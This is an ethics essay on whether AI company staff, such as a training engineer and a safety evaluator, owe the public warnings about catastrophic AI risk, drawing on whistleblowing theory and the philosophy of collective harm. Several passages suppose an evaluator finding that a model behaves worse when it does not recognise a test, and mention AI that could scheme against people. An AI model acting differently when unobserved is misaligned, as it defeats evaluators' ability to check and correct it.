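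If the evaluator's tests catch serious problems in models that the company would have released anyway, she is probably reducing the danger overall. Bengio complains that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough, but he doesn't say that it makes things worse. If the company reassures people by announcing that the model passed, however, and leaves out her finding that it behaves worse when it doesn't recognise a test, her work is helping to mislead the public. She would then have a remedial duty to get the claim corrected, much as the official in L'Aquila should have corrected his statement that there was no danger.

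### Why a warning, rather than stopping or repairing?

It isn't obvious why people who help to create a danger should owe the public a warning in particular. If the man on the bridge had a spare plank and some nails, he should mend the hole, and if he were making it bigger, he should stop. Section 39 requires only reasonable care to prevent or minimise the harm and doesn't specifically require a warning.

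One answer is that people who help create a danger owe the public at least a warning for as long as the danger continues, because a warning lets others protect themselves. The engineer can't remove the danger alone, because nobody yet knows how to make superintelligent AI safe. He could stop working on the models, but his colleagues would carry on and the models he had already improved would still exist. Whether he ought to leave, as Bengio urges, is a separate question. Either way, the public would still be exposed to a danger he helped create, and he could still warn them about it.

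The answer works less well for AI than for the legal examples. The patient with the Dalkon Shield could have it removed, Mel's neighbour could leave the car in the garage, and Samsung's customers could switch off their phones, but no single person can shut down the AI industry. A warning about AI mostly helps people protect themselves collectively, through governments, so it works only if many people hear it and act. Any one warning is therefore less valuable, but silence still isn't acceptable, because people can't act together against a danger they don't know about.

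People who are trying to fix a danger they helped create should still warn others of it until the fix works. In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit organisation that is trying to build AI that won't scheme against people, and the governments of Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work. If LawZero produces a reliable solution, warnings may become unnecessary, but until then people are still in danger.

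For the same reason, a remedial duty leaves the engineer less choice than the general duty to help others. Under the general duty, he could perhaps give money to a hospital instead of warning anyone. A donation wouldn't satisfy the remedial duty, just as the man with the piano couldn't make up for leaving the hole unmarked by giving to charity.

The man doesn't have to write a second sign if a good one is already there, though he should check that people can read it. Likewise, the engineer has to make sure that the people he helped to endanger have had a clear warning, but he doesn't always have to write it himself. If colleagues have already given one, adding his name may be enough. He would have to do more if the public had misunderstood the warning, or if his company were telling people not to worry.

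## What if one researcher's part is tiny, or someone else would have done the work?

Suppose that a frontier AI company employs 5,000 people, and that their work creates a 5 percent chance of killing all 8 billion people alive. That is 400 million deaths in expectation. Dividing them equally among the staff gives:

5% × 8,000,000,000 ÷ 5,000 = 80,000

The training engineer's part in the risk amounts to 80,000 expected deaths, so an evening spent on a warning is not too much to ask of him. But suppose an equally good engineer had applied for his job and would have started the same week. The risk would then have been 5 percent with or without him, so he made no difference to it.

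These numbers are only illustrative, and the company's cook shouldn't get the same share as its head of research. But better numbers wouldn't close the gap, because the two calculations measure different things. The first divides responsibility for a danger among the people who produced it. The second compares what happened with what would have happened if one person had acted differently. Someone deciding whether to take a job mostly needs the second, but it can't settle on its own who owes the public a warning. If all 5,000 people would have been replaced, the differences they made would add up to zero, and by that measure nobody would be responsible for the 400 million expected deaths.

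The engineer therefore has two excuses, that his part was tiny and that someone else would have done it, and either can be true without the other. For example, a bomber pilot plays a large part in a raid even if another pilot was ready to fly the plane, while a specialist may make one small component that nobody else could have made.

### When everyone's part is small

At an AI company, some people collect data, others write training code, and executives decide what to release, so nearly everyone can truthfully say they did only a small part of the work. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described this problem in government and called it the *problem of many hands*. So many officials contribute to a policy that it is hard to hold any of them responsible for it. Thompson thought we should judge officials individually, by what they contributed and what they knew, rather than blame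 only the person at the top or only the organisation as a whole.

If having a small part in a harm were an excuse, it would excuse everyone when many people each contribute a little. Glover (1975), in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, imagines a hundred armed bandits who each take one villager's lunch. A week later they come back with moral qualms. Each bowl contains a hundred beans, and nobody would notice one missing, so each bandit takes a single bean from each of the hundred bowls. The villagers go just as hungry as before, yet no bandit has noticeably harmed any of them. Glover concludes that if a hundred acts like yours add up to a noticeable harm, you have done a hundredth of that harm.

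A dangerous model could result from thousands of changes that each make training slightly cheaper and look harmless on their own.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes several "mistakes in moral mathematics" that make small contributions look innocent. One mistake is ignoring tiny chances. It may be irrational to think about a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but a nuclear engineer should certainly think about the same chance of killing a million people. If every important component in every reactor had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day, a catastrophe would soon happen.

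Another mistake is to consider only the effects of each act by itself. Parfit imagines that X and Y both shoot him, and that either shot alone would have killed him. Neither X nor Y made a difference, given what the other did, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did anything wrong. Parfit argues that they acted wrongly because they killed him together.

But Parfit also thinks it is a mistake to divide a result into equal shares and treat your share as what you achieved. In his example, floodwater has trapped a hundred miners, and four people must stand on a platform to raise the lift that will save them. Four others are ready to do it. If you join them, your equal share of the rescue is twenty lives, but if you go elsewhere, you can save ten other people by yourself. If you chose by the larger share, you would join the four, and those ten people would die needlessly. So the engineer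 can't use the figure of 80,000 to decide what to do next, even if it is a reminder that he took part in something very dangerous.

### Could one person tip the balance?

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, argues that a small contribution usually has a small chance of making a big difference. In his example, a butcher sells factory-farmed chickens and orders another crate of 25 whenever he has sold 25. Most purchases change nothing, but customers don't know how many chickens the shop will sell that day, so each purchase has a 1 in 25 chance of causing an extra order. On average, buying one chicken makes one more chicken suffer.

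We can apply this to the engineer if we ignore his replacement for now. AI either kills everyone or it doesn't, so a little more capability, or a release a few weeks earlier, might decide the outcome. If exactly one of the 5,000 staff decides it, and he is as likely as anyone to be that person, he has a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing 400 million expected deaths. That is again 80,000 expected deaths, but now as an estimate of the difference he makes. Kagan rejects equal shares as creative bookkeeping, because belonging to a group that does harm doesn't show that your own act had any effect.

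The philosopher Julia Nefsky replied to Kagan in a 2011 paper, *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm*, and doubted that every case of this kind has a trigger. *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) describes another objection from her later survey of the debate. Shoppers who learned that the supply chain contains buffers, such as spare stock, would have good reason to think that one purchase is much less likely to matter than the average suggests. Nefsky takes this objection from Mark Budolfson, whose *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (2018) rejects Kagan's kind of answer. On the other side, *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) argues that in these cases either many people each make a very small difference or a few people trigger a large one, and that the expected harm is much the same either way.

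An AI company could have buffers too. If 4,000 of its 5,000 people could have built the same model just as quickly, any one of the 5,000 could have stayed at home without changing anything. Kagan accepts that someone who knows they are in this position makes no difference. He imagines a customer who learns from a reliable source that exactly 66 other people will buy chickens that day. A 67th purchase won't trigger an order, so on Kagan's view the customer may as well buy one.

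The engineer has had no such phone call. His company is in a race, and it presumably wouldn't have offered him shares worth more than his house if it thought he made no difference. So many lives are at stake that even if his chance of changing the outcome were a thousand times smaller than 1 in 5,000, it would still amount to 80 expected deaths.

### Taking part

The philosopher Christopher Kutz thinks that people can be responsible for a harm even if their own part made no difference to it. In *Complicity* (2000) he discusses the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. So many aircraft took part that almost no single crew affected how much of the city burned, but an airman who dropped his bombs can't say that he had nothing to do with the fire.

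Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, explains Kutz's view that people take part in a joint project when they act with a *participatory intention*, an intention to do their part in it. On this view, they can then say "we did it" along with the others, even if the result would have been the same without them.

The engineer intends to help build the most capable model his company can make. He doesn't intend to kill anyone, but he believes that such models may kill most of humanity. If exposing people to that risk is wrong, he is complicit because he knowingly takes part, even if his own part changes nothing. Michael Davis built a theory of whistleblowing on a similar idea. Treating the engineer as complicit also makes the equal division unnecessary. He is one of 5,000 people who answer for the whole project, not just a five-thousandth of it,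 though some deserve much more blame than others.

Nefsky isn't satisfied with this. She borrows a case from Parfit in which ten thousand people each have a pint of water to pour into a cart, which will carry it to ten thousand thirsty men in the desert. One pint gives each man barely a drop. Kutz can say you should pour yours in because you would be doing your part. Nefsky asks why pouring it counts as doing your part if the pint is useless. If it counts only because it expresses solidarity, you could hold up a supportive banner instead and keep your water. She thinks any good answer has to show that the pint could help.

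That is a serious objection to using Kutz's view to explain why people should join in something good. It is a weaker objection to what he implies about the engineer, whose work does help build the model, even if somebody else could have done it.

Nefsky also shows why we shouldn't define taking part too loosely. Suppose villains are flooding a canal to drown a man who can't swim, and you get into the water to save him. Your body raises the water level slightly, but it would be ridiculous to say you joined in the drowning. The evaluator could make the same defence. Her work is part of what happens before a release, but if her tests really reduce the danger, she is more like the rescuer than the villains.

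### "If I don't, someone else will"

Glover considers a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that the research shouldn't happen, but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he doesn't. Glover points out that a hired killer could say the same. Still, he finds the argument hard to refute for anyone who judges decisions by their consequences, as he broadly does.

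He answers that the scientist has left out some of the consequences. If the scientist refused the job, he could look for more useful research, which the other applicants might not have bothered to do. Refusing on principle might also make the field slightly less respectable among his colleagues, whereas a rejected applicant would only complain about the lack of jobs. He could also campaign against such research without looking like a hypocrite. And if he accepts the job while secretly intending to work slowly, the dishonesty may spread to the rest of his life.

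Joe Benton's departure from Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 illustrates the first of these points. He left to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates the safety of AI companies' systems. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he argues that competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety. Even if Anthropic replaced him with somebody just as good, METR gained a researcher.

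Glover concedes that such side effects won't always settle the matter. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other job offers might be right to take the weapons job. The engineer is unlikely to be in that position, since people who can train frontier models can usually find other work.

The argument that someone else would do the work is also much more plausible for one person than for everyone together. A company could replace one pretraining researcher, but it probably couldn't find 5,000 equally good people if its entire staff refused to continue. Company leaders make a version of this argument about rival companies, which is harder to answer this way. In a statement to *Time* that Bengio quotes, Coxon said his colleagues kept working because of a sort of fatalism about the race. Each of them may have been right that quitting on their own would change little, but such fatalism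 is partly self-fulfilling if hundreds of people share it.

Parfit thinks that doing the best you can by yourself isn't always enough. You should also ask whether you belong to a group that could do better and, if you can, persuade it to do so. That is a reason for the engineer to talk to his colleagues as well as to the public.

### Would the replacement care less about safety?

A bolder version of the argument is that the replacement would be worse. In *Do you work at an AI lab?*, an online exchange, one writer begs people at AI companies to resign. A commenter who thinks AI will more likely than not kill everyone replies that these employees should stay, because whoever replaced them would probably be almost as good at making models more capable but care far less about the danger.

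A researcher who quits over AI's risks would plausibly be replaced by someone less worried, because people who worry about AI are more likely to resign over it, and people who don't are more willing to take the vacant jobs. It is less clear how much good the worried researcher does by staying. His private concern protects nobody if he spends his days making models stronger, exactly as his replacement would.

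The commenter's reason for staying is to be ready for the day when many staff try to convince their bosses to pause, or at least to move resources into alignment. Others in the exchange suggest a strike or a union, and debate whether strikers would lose their jobs or whether the publicity would protect them. All these plans require the worried researcher to speak up eventually. Someone who stays because a replacement would care less, but never speaks up, loses the main advantage of staying.

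Bengio wants safety-minded staff to leave, but he grants that they have real reasons to stay, including access to information and resources that the public lacks. That access would also make their warnings more useful.

### Would the replacement have warned anyone?

The engineer hasn't shown that he may keep quiet, even if he made no difference to the danger and did nothing wrong by taking the job because an equally good replacement was waiting. The replacement might have been just as silent about the risk. To excuse his silence, the engineer would have to show that someone else will give the public the same warning if he doesn't, and the fact that someone else would have written his code is no evidence of that.

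If a second man had been waiting to wheel an equally heavy piano across the footbridge, the plank would have broken that evening anyway. The first man would still have to put up a sign, and it would be no excuse that the second man might not have put one up.

Similarly, if the professor hadn't published her training method, another researcher might well have discovered it within a couple of years. That makes it harder to blame her for the danger, but it doesn't affect whether she should accept an interview tomorrow.

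People who judge acts purely by their consequences would object that the engineer's past doesn't matter in itself. They would say that he, like a dentist, should warn the public if that would do more good than anything else he could do. On that view, helping to create a danger gives nobody a special duty, whether or not they were replaceable. A special duty therefore depends on something like Kutz's idea that taking part matters in its own right, or on the common conviction that people should deal with the hazards they leave behind. But the purely consequentialist view doesn't excuse silence either, because it compares speaking with not speaking, and whether a rejected job applicant would have done the engineer's work doesn't affect that comparison.

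Resigning isn't a substitute for warning the public. Glover discusses a principle from the novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who said that a lie might come into the world and even dominate it, but not through him. Glover admires people who live by this, but worries that they sometimes avoid doing wrong themselves in ways that leave others worse off. A researcher who resigns quietly is open to that criticism, since the company fills the vacancy and the public learns nothing.

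### What if companies hire only people who keep quiet?

An AI company could respond to public warnings by replacing the people who give them with people who won't. The engineer might then argue that speaking out is self-defeating, because the public would get one warning from him and afterward the company would employ nobody willing to give another.

This would be a real loss, because nobody still inside the company would back up a warning the way Hubinger and Marks backed up Coxon's. The evaluator might reasonably wait a few weeks if she expects to learn something much more important and would lose her access by speaking now.

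If everyone who is willing to warn the public keeps quiet in order to stay, the company has a silent staff without needing to screen anyone, so the fear of screening can't justify never speaking. Screening would also be difficult. Interviewers can't easily tell which applicants will speak up in three years, and a company that rejected everyone who worried about AI would lose many of the people who know most about making it safe. Hubinger and Marks kept their jobs, which suggests that at least one company was unwilling to remove everyone who spoke.

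One researcher speaking out may also make it easier for others to do so. Glover calls this kind of self-reinforcing effect a *spiral*. For example, a small party that wins more votes looks more electable, so it wins more votes next time. He also thinks that acts of moral independence "help to create a climate where social pressures are less". A company can fairly easily replace one researcher who speaks out, but replacing two hundred would be expensive and would make the news.

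## When do theories of whistleblowing require an employee to speak?

In 2015 Tyler Shultz, who worked at the blood-testing company Theranos, found that it was deceiving regulators and investors about how well its products worked, and he told a state regulator. His case, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics*, has the five features most definitions of *whistleblowing* share. Shultz was an insider, he revealed information that wasn't public, the information concerned illegal or immoral conduct, he went outside the normal chain of command, and he wanted to stop the problem.

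Theories of when an employee must blow the whistle mostly rely on grounds that also apply outside the workplace, such as the need to prevent harm or the person's own part in a wrong. But many business ethicists think employees owe their firm some loyalty, so revealing its secrets needs a justification that warning neighbours about a gas leak doesn't. Others think a job is just an exchange of labour for money and creates no duty of loyalty, though an employee who has signed a confidentiality agreement has still made a promise.

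### De George's five conditions

The business ethicist Richard De George proposed the best-known test. Lee (2006), in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, quotes a version for engineers and other employees of large corporations. They may go public about a product's safety if three things are true:

1. The product will do serious and considerable harm.
2. They have told their superiors about their concerns.
3. Their immediate superiors have done nothing satisfactory, and they have then tried every other channel in the company, including the board.

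Going public becomes a duty only if two more things are true:

4. They have documents that would persuade a fair-minded outsider that they are right and the company is wrong.
5. There is strong evidence that publicity will actually prevent the harm.

De George's theory is about preventing harm and closely resembles the duty of easy rescue. The web journal LLRX describes speaking out when all five conditions are met as "minimally decent Samaritanism", the least a decent person would do for a stranger. De George requires a good chance of success because whistleblowers often suffer for speaking out, and he doesn't think anyone is obliged to accept that if it would achieve nothing.

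TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?* sets less strict conditions. The employee needs only good reason to believe that speaking will probably prevent the harm without too great a sacrifice, and she can skip internal steps if the danger to others or to herself makes them unreasonable.

### The engineer and the evaluator on De George's test

The training engineer and the evaluator both put the chance of catastrophe at one in ten, so neither knows that AI *will* do serious harm. The version of the test in *Corporate whistleblowing* (Novakovic, 2023) requires a "serious and likely danger", and one in ten isn't likely. But nobody thinks an engineer should keep quiet about a one in ten chance that a bridge will collapse, so a sensible version of the test has to let the size of the harm make up for a lower probability, and both employees meet that version.

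Telling their superiors is a slightly odd requirement here, because the chief executive already believes the same thing, but it is still useful because he may not know how many of his staff object. The evaluator reports her results to her managers anyway, but De George would want her to tell them that she objects to releasing the model as it is. Raising safety concerns as part of her job can also count against her. AIWI, a group that supports insiders at AI companies, says in its *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) that employers may argue that evaluators who raised concerns were "merely doing their job" and so deserve no protection as whistleblowers.

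Neither employee has tried the board or any other internal channel. Some companies have formal channels, such as Microsoft, where staff can report concerns about its AI safety framework anonymously, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). But The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative* reports that most insiders at frontier companies don't know whether their employer has a whistleblowing policy. Employees can't exhaust channels they don't know about, but they can ask whether any exist.

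The two employees differ most in their evidence. The evaluator's test results would convince an impartial reader that the model behaves worse when it doesn't recognise a test, but not that AI may kill most of humanity. The engineer has little written evidence except published research, which experts have read and still disagree about.

The evaluator also has a better chance of success than the engineer, if her goal is narrow. Publishing her result might well force the company to fix the model or delay its release, but nobody could have strong evidence that it would prevent a global catastrophe. The engineer can't name a decision that his warning would change.

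So under De George's test, the evaluator may have to reveal her result if the board ignores her, while the engineer has no duty to sound a general alarm, however frightened he is. The demand for proof makes sense for the evaluator, who would be breaking a promise and might badly damage the company. It makes much less sense for the engineer if he would only sign a public letter about published research, because a duty that takes an evening to fulfill should need less proof than one that would wreck a career.

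### Boisjoly and Davis's three paradoxes

Roger Boisjoly was an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets for the space shuttle. In January 1986 he warned his bosses and NASA officials that the boosters' rubber O-ring seals could fail in cold weather. They launched Challenger anyway. Chapman University's *The Whistle Blowers* (2013) describes his relief as he watched the liftoff on television and his horror when the shuttle exploded just over a minute later. All seven astronauts died. According to *NASA Virtue Ethics* (2020), Boisjoly then testified to the presidential commission investigating the disaster that top managers at both organisations had known about problems with the seals.

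The philosopher Michael Davis used that testimony to argue that theories like De George's don't fit real whistleblowers. He described three paradoxes.

The *paradox of burden* is that these theories require people to speak only when they can do so without much sacrifice, yet whistleblowers usually sacrifice a great deal. By that standard, hardly any famous whistleblower had a duty to speak. According to NSPE's *Whistleblowing*, Thiokol retaliated against Boisjoly, and his situation didn't improve even after the head of the commission publicly criticised the company. Novakovic recounts that Jeff Morris lost his job, his family and his health after exposing harmful financial advice at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia.

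The *paradox of missing harm* is that whistleblowers often don't prevent any serious injury. Boisjoly's testimony, for example, came too late to save the Challenger astronauts.

The *paradox of failure* is that whistleblowers rarely have the good reason to expect success that the theory requires. Boisjoly couldn't stop the Challenger launch even by talking directly to people who could have stopped it.

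A defender of De George could reply that perhaps Boisjoly and Morris did more than they had to. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022) raises that possibility, given that whistleblowers risk demotion, dismissal and even prison. The defender could add that whistleblowers sometimes succeed. Boisjoly's testimony may have helped prevent another accident with the same seals. Morris spent five years trying to get the bank and its regulator to act, then went to the press in 2013, and his story helped bring about a royal commission into the financial industry.

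The paradox of failure is still a problem when the danger is AI. No single researcher could show in advance that a warning would prevent a catastrophe, so under De George's original wording none of them would have to speak, even if a few hundred warnings together might persuade a government to act.

### Davis's answer: complicity

Davis thinks a whistleblower's obligation should "derive from complicity in wrongdoing rather than from the ability to prevent harm", in a passage that Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing* quotes. In his view an employee must speak out if:

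- she belongs to the organisation voluntarily, and what she would reveal comes from her work there;
- she believes that the organisation is doing something seriously wrong;
- she believes that her work will contribute to the wrong if she keeps quiet;
- both beliefs are true, and she has good reason to hold them.

Davis's theory can require an employee to speak even if she has no documents that would convince an outsider and no prospect of success. Like Kutz, Davis holds people responsible for what they knowingly take part in.

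This fits Boisjoly's testimony well, because he would have joined in a cover-up if he had helped his managers hide what they knew. It fits his feelings less well. He told the Associated Press in 1988 that he had long felt guilty because he "hadn't done more to stop it", which sounds like regret over a harm he failed to prevent.

The engineer and the evaluator both joined their company voluntarily. The evaluator got her result directly through her own work, and the engineer learned of his colleagues' private fears the same way.

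The evaluator could also identify a clear wrong if the company announced that the model had passed its tests but left out her finding. She would end her part in the deception by speaking.

Speaking does much less to reduce the engineer's complicity, because his code makes the models stronger whether he warns anyone or not. Davis allows for such cases, since his theory requires that the engineer's work contribute to the wrong if he stays silent, but not that it stop contributing if he speaks. But someone who wants to stop being complicit in building a dangerous model should presumably stop building it, and Davis's theory doesn't explain why the engineer should also warn the public. The remedial duty explains this better, since a warning can help the people he has endangered even if it doesn't make him less complicit.

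Davis's theory also covers only current insiders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many people find this counterintuitive because it excludes famous whistleblowers such as Edward Snowden and Jeffrey Wigand, who exposed the tobacco industry. Coxon announced his resignation and issued his warning at the same time. It would be strange if resigning a week earlier had freed him from any duty to tell the public why he left.

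*Silence as complicity and action as silence* argues that silence can itself make someone complicit. Its example is a person who knows that a colleague is sexually harassing students and doesn't report it. Similarly, an evaluator could be complicit by staying silent about a danger, even if their work adds nothing to it. But on this account, people are complicit because they fail to meet an obligation to report, so complicity can't explain why they had that obligation.

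### Whistleblowing as part of the job

De George and Davis both picture a lone employee who decides to defy an employer. The political philosophers Ceva and Bocchiola, in *Is Whistleblowing a Duty?*, argue that this kind of whistleblowing can be praiseworthy but isn't a duty. They think whistleblowing is a duty only when it is part of how an organisation holds itself to account. *Theories of whistleblowing* (Ceva and Bocchiola, 2019) contrasts an extraordinary act of conscience with an ordinary practice of *answerability*, which allows an organisation to correct its own mistakes. *Whistleblowing, or the resistance to institutional wrongdoing from within* (Bocchiola and Ceva, 2021) stresses that overseeing an institution is primarily the job of its own members.

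This suits the evaluator, whose job is already to find a model's faults. She would have to raise her result with the board routinely, without first proving that doing so would avert a disaster. The engineer would share the responsibility for asking awkward questions.

It is less clear that either of them would have to tell the public. Snowden and Chelsea Manning, two of the main examples in Ceva and Bocchiola's book, worked for a government, which has to answer to its citizens. A private company answers mainly to its owners, its customers and the law. Nobody elected AI companies to work for the benefit of humanity, though a company that says it does so may seem more like a government.

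*Whistleblowing and complicity in normative theorizing on political corruption* criticises a related theory by Ceva and Ferretti, defends whistleblowing as a last resort, and argues that people's power to resist unjust practices varies with their level in a hierarchy. That last point is fair, since an engineer who has no say in what his company releases can't be as answerable for it as the chief executive.

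### Is it wrong to take a lawful risk openly?

Davis's theory applies to the engineer only if his company is doing something seriously wrong. The company can reply that training a more capable model is legal, and that it has publicly warned that the technology could end in disaster.

A company can act irresponsibly without breaking the law. Boisjoly called the decision to launch Challenger "irresponsible", and people can agree with him without checking whether it was illegal. A company that is open about what it is doing has a better defense, at least against the charge of deception, but it can still be reckless, as is a driver who announces that he is about to go through a village at 100 miles an hour.

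Taking a risk isn't always wrong, and the chief executive may sincerely believe that careless rivals would build the same models if his company stopped. Because so much is at stake, the engineer should accept that defence only on very good evidence. If the defence fails, the company is doing serious wrong, even if it acts lawfully and openly. But reasonable employees could disagree about whether it fails.

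That makes Davis's theory an awkward basis for a duty to warn. People crossing the footbridge need to know about the hole whether or not anyone did wrong in making it. But if the engineer accepts his company's defence, he has nothing to reveal under the theory, even though he thinks the company may kill nearly everyone.

### Is the warning whistleblowing at all?

Some definitions of whistleblowing are broad enough to include dangers that break no law. *Blowing Whistles on Transnational Social Media* quotes one by John Boatright that covers conduct significantly opposed to the public interest, and the Engineering Council's *Guidance on Whistleblowing for engineers and technicians* (2025) covers concerns about risk as well as wrongdoing. In an example from LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a safety tester finds that a model can give a would-be terrorist extremely effective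 help with making a biological weapon, and the company releases it anyway. A tester who reports this to the government is plainly a whistleblower, even if the release was legal.

But the tester reveals something outsiders didn't know, which Boatright's definition also requires. An engineer who warns of a danger his company has already acknowledged isn't blowing the whistle, because he reveals nothing new. The evaluator would be blowing the whistle if she published her result, and so would someone who showed that executives were reassuring the public about a model that terrified them in private.

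*Whistleblowing and the machine* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) discusses whether AI systems should blow the whistle, and uses a definition from Peter Jubb that describes whistleblowing as a "non-obligatory" act. Taken literally, this would mean that nobody could ever have a duty to blow the whistle, but a definition shouldn't settle that moral question.

If the engineer's warning isn't whistleblowing, he may lose some legal protection, since many whistleblower laws cover only reports of lawbreaking. But he also has less to justify because he breaks no promise, so he doesn't need to go to the board first or collect documents. His general duty to help and his remedial duty still apply, since both can hold even when nothing is secret and no one has done wrong.

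The journalists who wanted screenshots from Coxon were therefore asking for a whistleblower's evidence from someone who was mostly giving a warning. Their request was more reasonable where he accused two companies of acting irresponsibly, because a person who makes an accusation should be ready to support it.

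## Does profiting from risky AI development add to the duty?

The man who broke the footbridge has to put up a warning sign whether he was moving the piano as a favour to his sister or charging £200. If he was charging, though, people would have less patience with complaints that the sign cost him £5.

Many AI researchers stand to make far more than £200. In September Nolan reported that Anthropic was preparing to list its shares at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and OpenAI at more than $1 trillion. Both companies pay staff partly in shares. People who grow rich from a technology they think may kill everyone seem to owe the rest of us something, but it might be money rather than a warning.

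The engineer profits from AI and also helps to build it, so it is hard to tell which fact matters. Suppose instead that the first cook at a frontier AI company took part of her pay in shares, which have made her a millionaire. She has never worked on a model and knows no more about AI than her neighbours do.

### Do people who benefit from a wrong owe its victims?

The political philosopher Daniel Butt, in *On Benefiting from Injustice* (2007), argues that people can owe something to the victims of a wrong because they benefited from it, even if they didn't commit the wrong and couldn't have avoided the benefit. He imagines four people on an island who each need 200 kilos of an edible root a year. A works all day and grows 700 kilos, while B, C and D work much less and grow 200 each. Then D secretly diverts an underground river to steal B's and C's water, but makes a mistake that doubles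 B's harvest to 400 kilos and leaves C and D with nothing. D dies, and C will starve without help.

A could spare the food most easily, but Butt finds it objectionable to make A provide it when B has a surplus that came from the act that ruined C. If we condemn a wrong but won't help to undo it because we benefited from it, he writes, "the refusal undermines the condemnation". That should trouble an engineer who calls the AI race reckless while his shares rise in value.

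This idea is called the *beneficiary pays principle*. According to *The Paradox of the Benefiting Samaritan*, philosophers have recently used it to argue that citizens of wealthy countries should help pay for climate change because they benefited from the growth that past emissions made possible.

Robert Fullinwider, a critic of the principle, imagines that you are on holiday when your neighbour's enemy tricks builders into resurfacing your drive instead of the neighbour's. Your neighbour has already paid. Fullinwider thinks reimbursing him would be generous but not required. Butt replies that you may owe him part of the money. If the work cost £500 and you would happily have paid £200 for it, you can give him £200 and be no worse off than if nothing had happened. Butt doesn't think you owe more than that, and he thinks you owe nothing if the enemy repays your neighbour in full.

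Others limit the duty further. Haydar and Øverland (2014), in *The Normative Implications of Benefiting from Injustice*, argue that beneficiaries are strongly required to give up the benefits only if other factors are also present. Barry and Wiens (2014) object that defenders of such duties have neglected cases where a duty on the beneficiary is implausible. Their own test is whether receiving and keeping the benefit sustains the harm. If you keep a stolen bicycle that you bought in good faith, you sustain the harm because the owner remains without it. A locksmith who gets extra work after a series of burglaries also benefits from a wrong, but keeping his earnings doesn't stop the victims from recovering their property.

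The cook is more like the locksmith, because the danger from AI would be the same if she gave her shares away. But even if she owes something, she doesn't owe a warning. B owes C food, and explaining what happened to the river wouldn't provide it. If B had noticed the dry soil in time to save the crop, B should have told C, but so should A if A had noticed it.

### Lawful pay and harm that hasn't happened

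The engineer could object that his pay isn't stolen property, because his company gave it to him for his work and nobody broke the law. But B broke no law either, so legality doesn't settle the matter. The objection is stronger if the company is doing nothing wrong, since the beneficiary pays principle applies only when someone has done wrong.

Even if the company is acting wrongly, the engineer has benefited only by the difference between his pay and what he would have earned elsewhere. If he makes $900,000 a year and could have made $300,000 writing software for a bank, his benefit is $600,000 at most. This limit might not apply if he shares the blame, because Butt designed it to protect innocent people. Fullinwider also suggests that people who knowingly and voluntarily benefit from a wrong may not be entirely innocent of it, and perhaps should bear some of the costs. That fits the engineer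 better than the cook. But his duty would then come from knowingly taking part, which could be enough to create a remedial duty even without the money.

Another problem is that the catastrophe the engineer fears, in which AI kills most of humanity, hasn't happened. *Benefiting from Injustice and the Common-Source Problem* explains that the principle relies on a common source, typically a wrongfully harmful act, that connects the people who gained with the people who suffered. Exposing people to a serious risk may already wrong them, but the principle is mainly about making up for losses, and nobody has suffered this loss yet. Nobody could compensate the victims of an extinction, so the engineer's money could help them only if he spent it beforehand on making the catastrophe less likely. That is a reason to give to safety research rather than to make a public statement.

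### Is it fair to keep the winnings?

Coxon accused AI companies of gambling with our lives, whereas gamblers normally risk their own money. The engineer will be rich if the gamble goes well and will die with everyone else if it goes badly. He can fairly say that he shares the loss, and that others will benefit if AI produces new medicines and cheaper goods. But most of the people whose lives are at stake will never own shares like his, and nobody asked whether they wanted to take part.

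Companies have started to offer the public a share. Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI outline plans to share AI wealth with public*, report that Anthropic has pledged 5 percent of its shares to a public benefit fund. Its seven co-founders also say they will give away 80 percent of their own equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Suppose the company is worth $2 trillion and the fund divides its shares equally among everyone alive. Each person would get:

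5% × $2,000,000,000,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = $12.50

Anthropic isn't offering the $12.50 as payment for a risk of death, and almost nobody would accept a one in ten chance of dying for that amount. Sharing the gains more generously would make the risk less unfair, but people would still bear it without having agreed to it.

The public can't agree to a risk, or try to stop it, unless someone tells them about it. That is a reason to warn them, but it would be just as strong if the engineer were unpaid, because working for free gives no one more right to risk other people's lives in secret.

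Profit can still make silence worse. Some researchers keep quiet because they are unsure of their facts or don't want to frighten people. The engineer already had a duty to warn people about a threat to their lives, and neglecting it to protect the value of his shares is worse than neglecting it for either of those reasons.

### Disclosing a financial interest

A doctor who recommends a drug should tell her patients if the manufacturer pays her. This duty to disclose doesn't establish a duty to warn, because it covers her payments rather than the drug's dangers, and it applies only if she recommends the drug. Similarly, an engineer who never talks about AI in public has no duty to disclose his shares in an AI company.

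Selling the shares is different, because an insider shouldn't sell to people who don't know about a serious problem at the company, just as someone selling a house with cracked foundations should tell the buyer. But the insider owes this duty to buyers, who might be satisfied with a lower price. Meeting it does nothing for people who will never buy the shares but could die if the technology goes wrong.

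Disclosing financial interests matters a great deal when a researcher warns the public. Some people suspect that talk of extinction is advertising, since a product that could end the world must be powerful. Coxon told Axios that he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", because his shares there had never vested (become his to keep). But he kept his OpenAI equity, so a suspicious reader could wonder whether he was helping Anthropic's main rival. That suspicion is weak, because he criticised both companies and wanted the whole industry to slow down, which would presumably hurt the value of OpenAI's shares. But readers need to know about both sets of shares to judge that.

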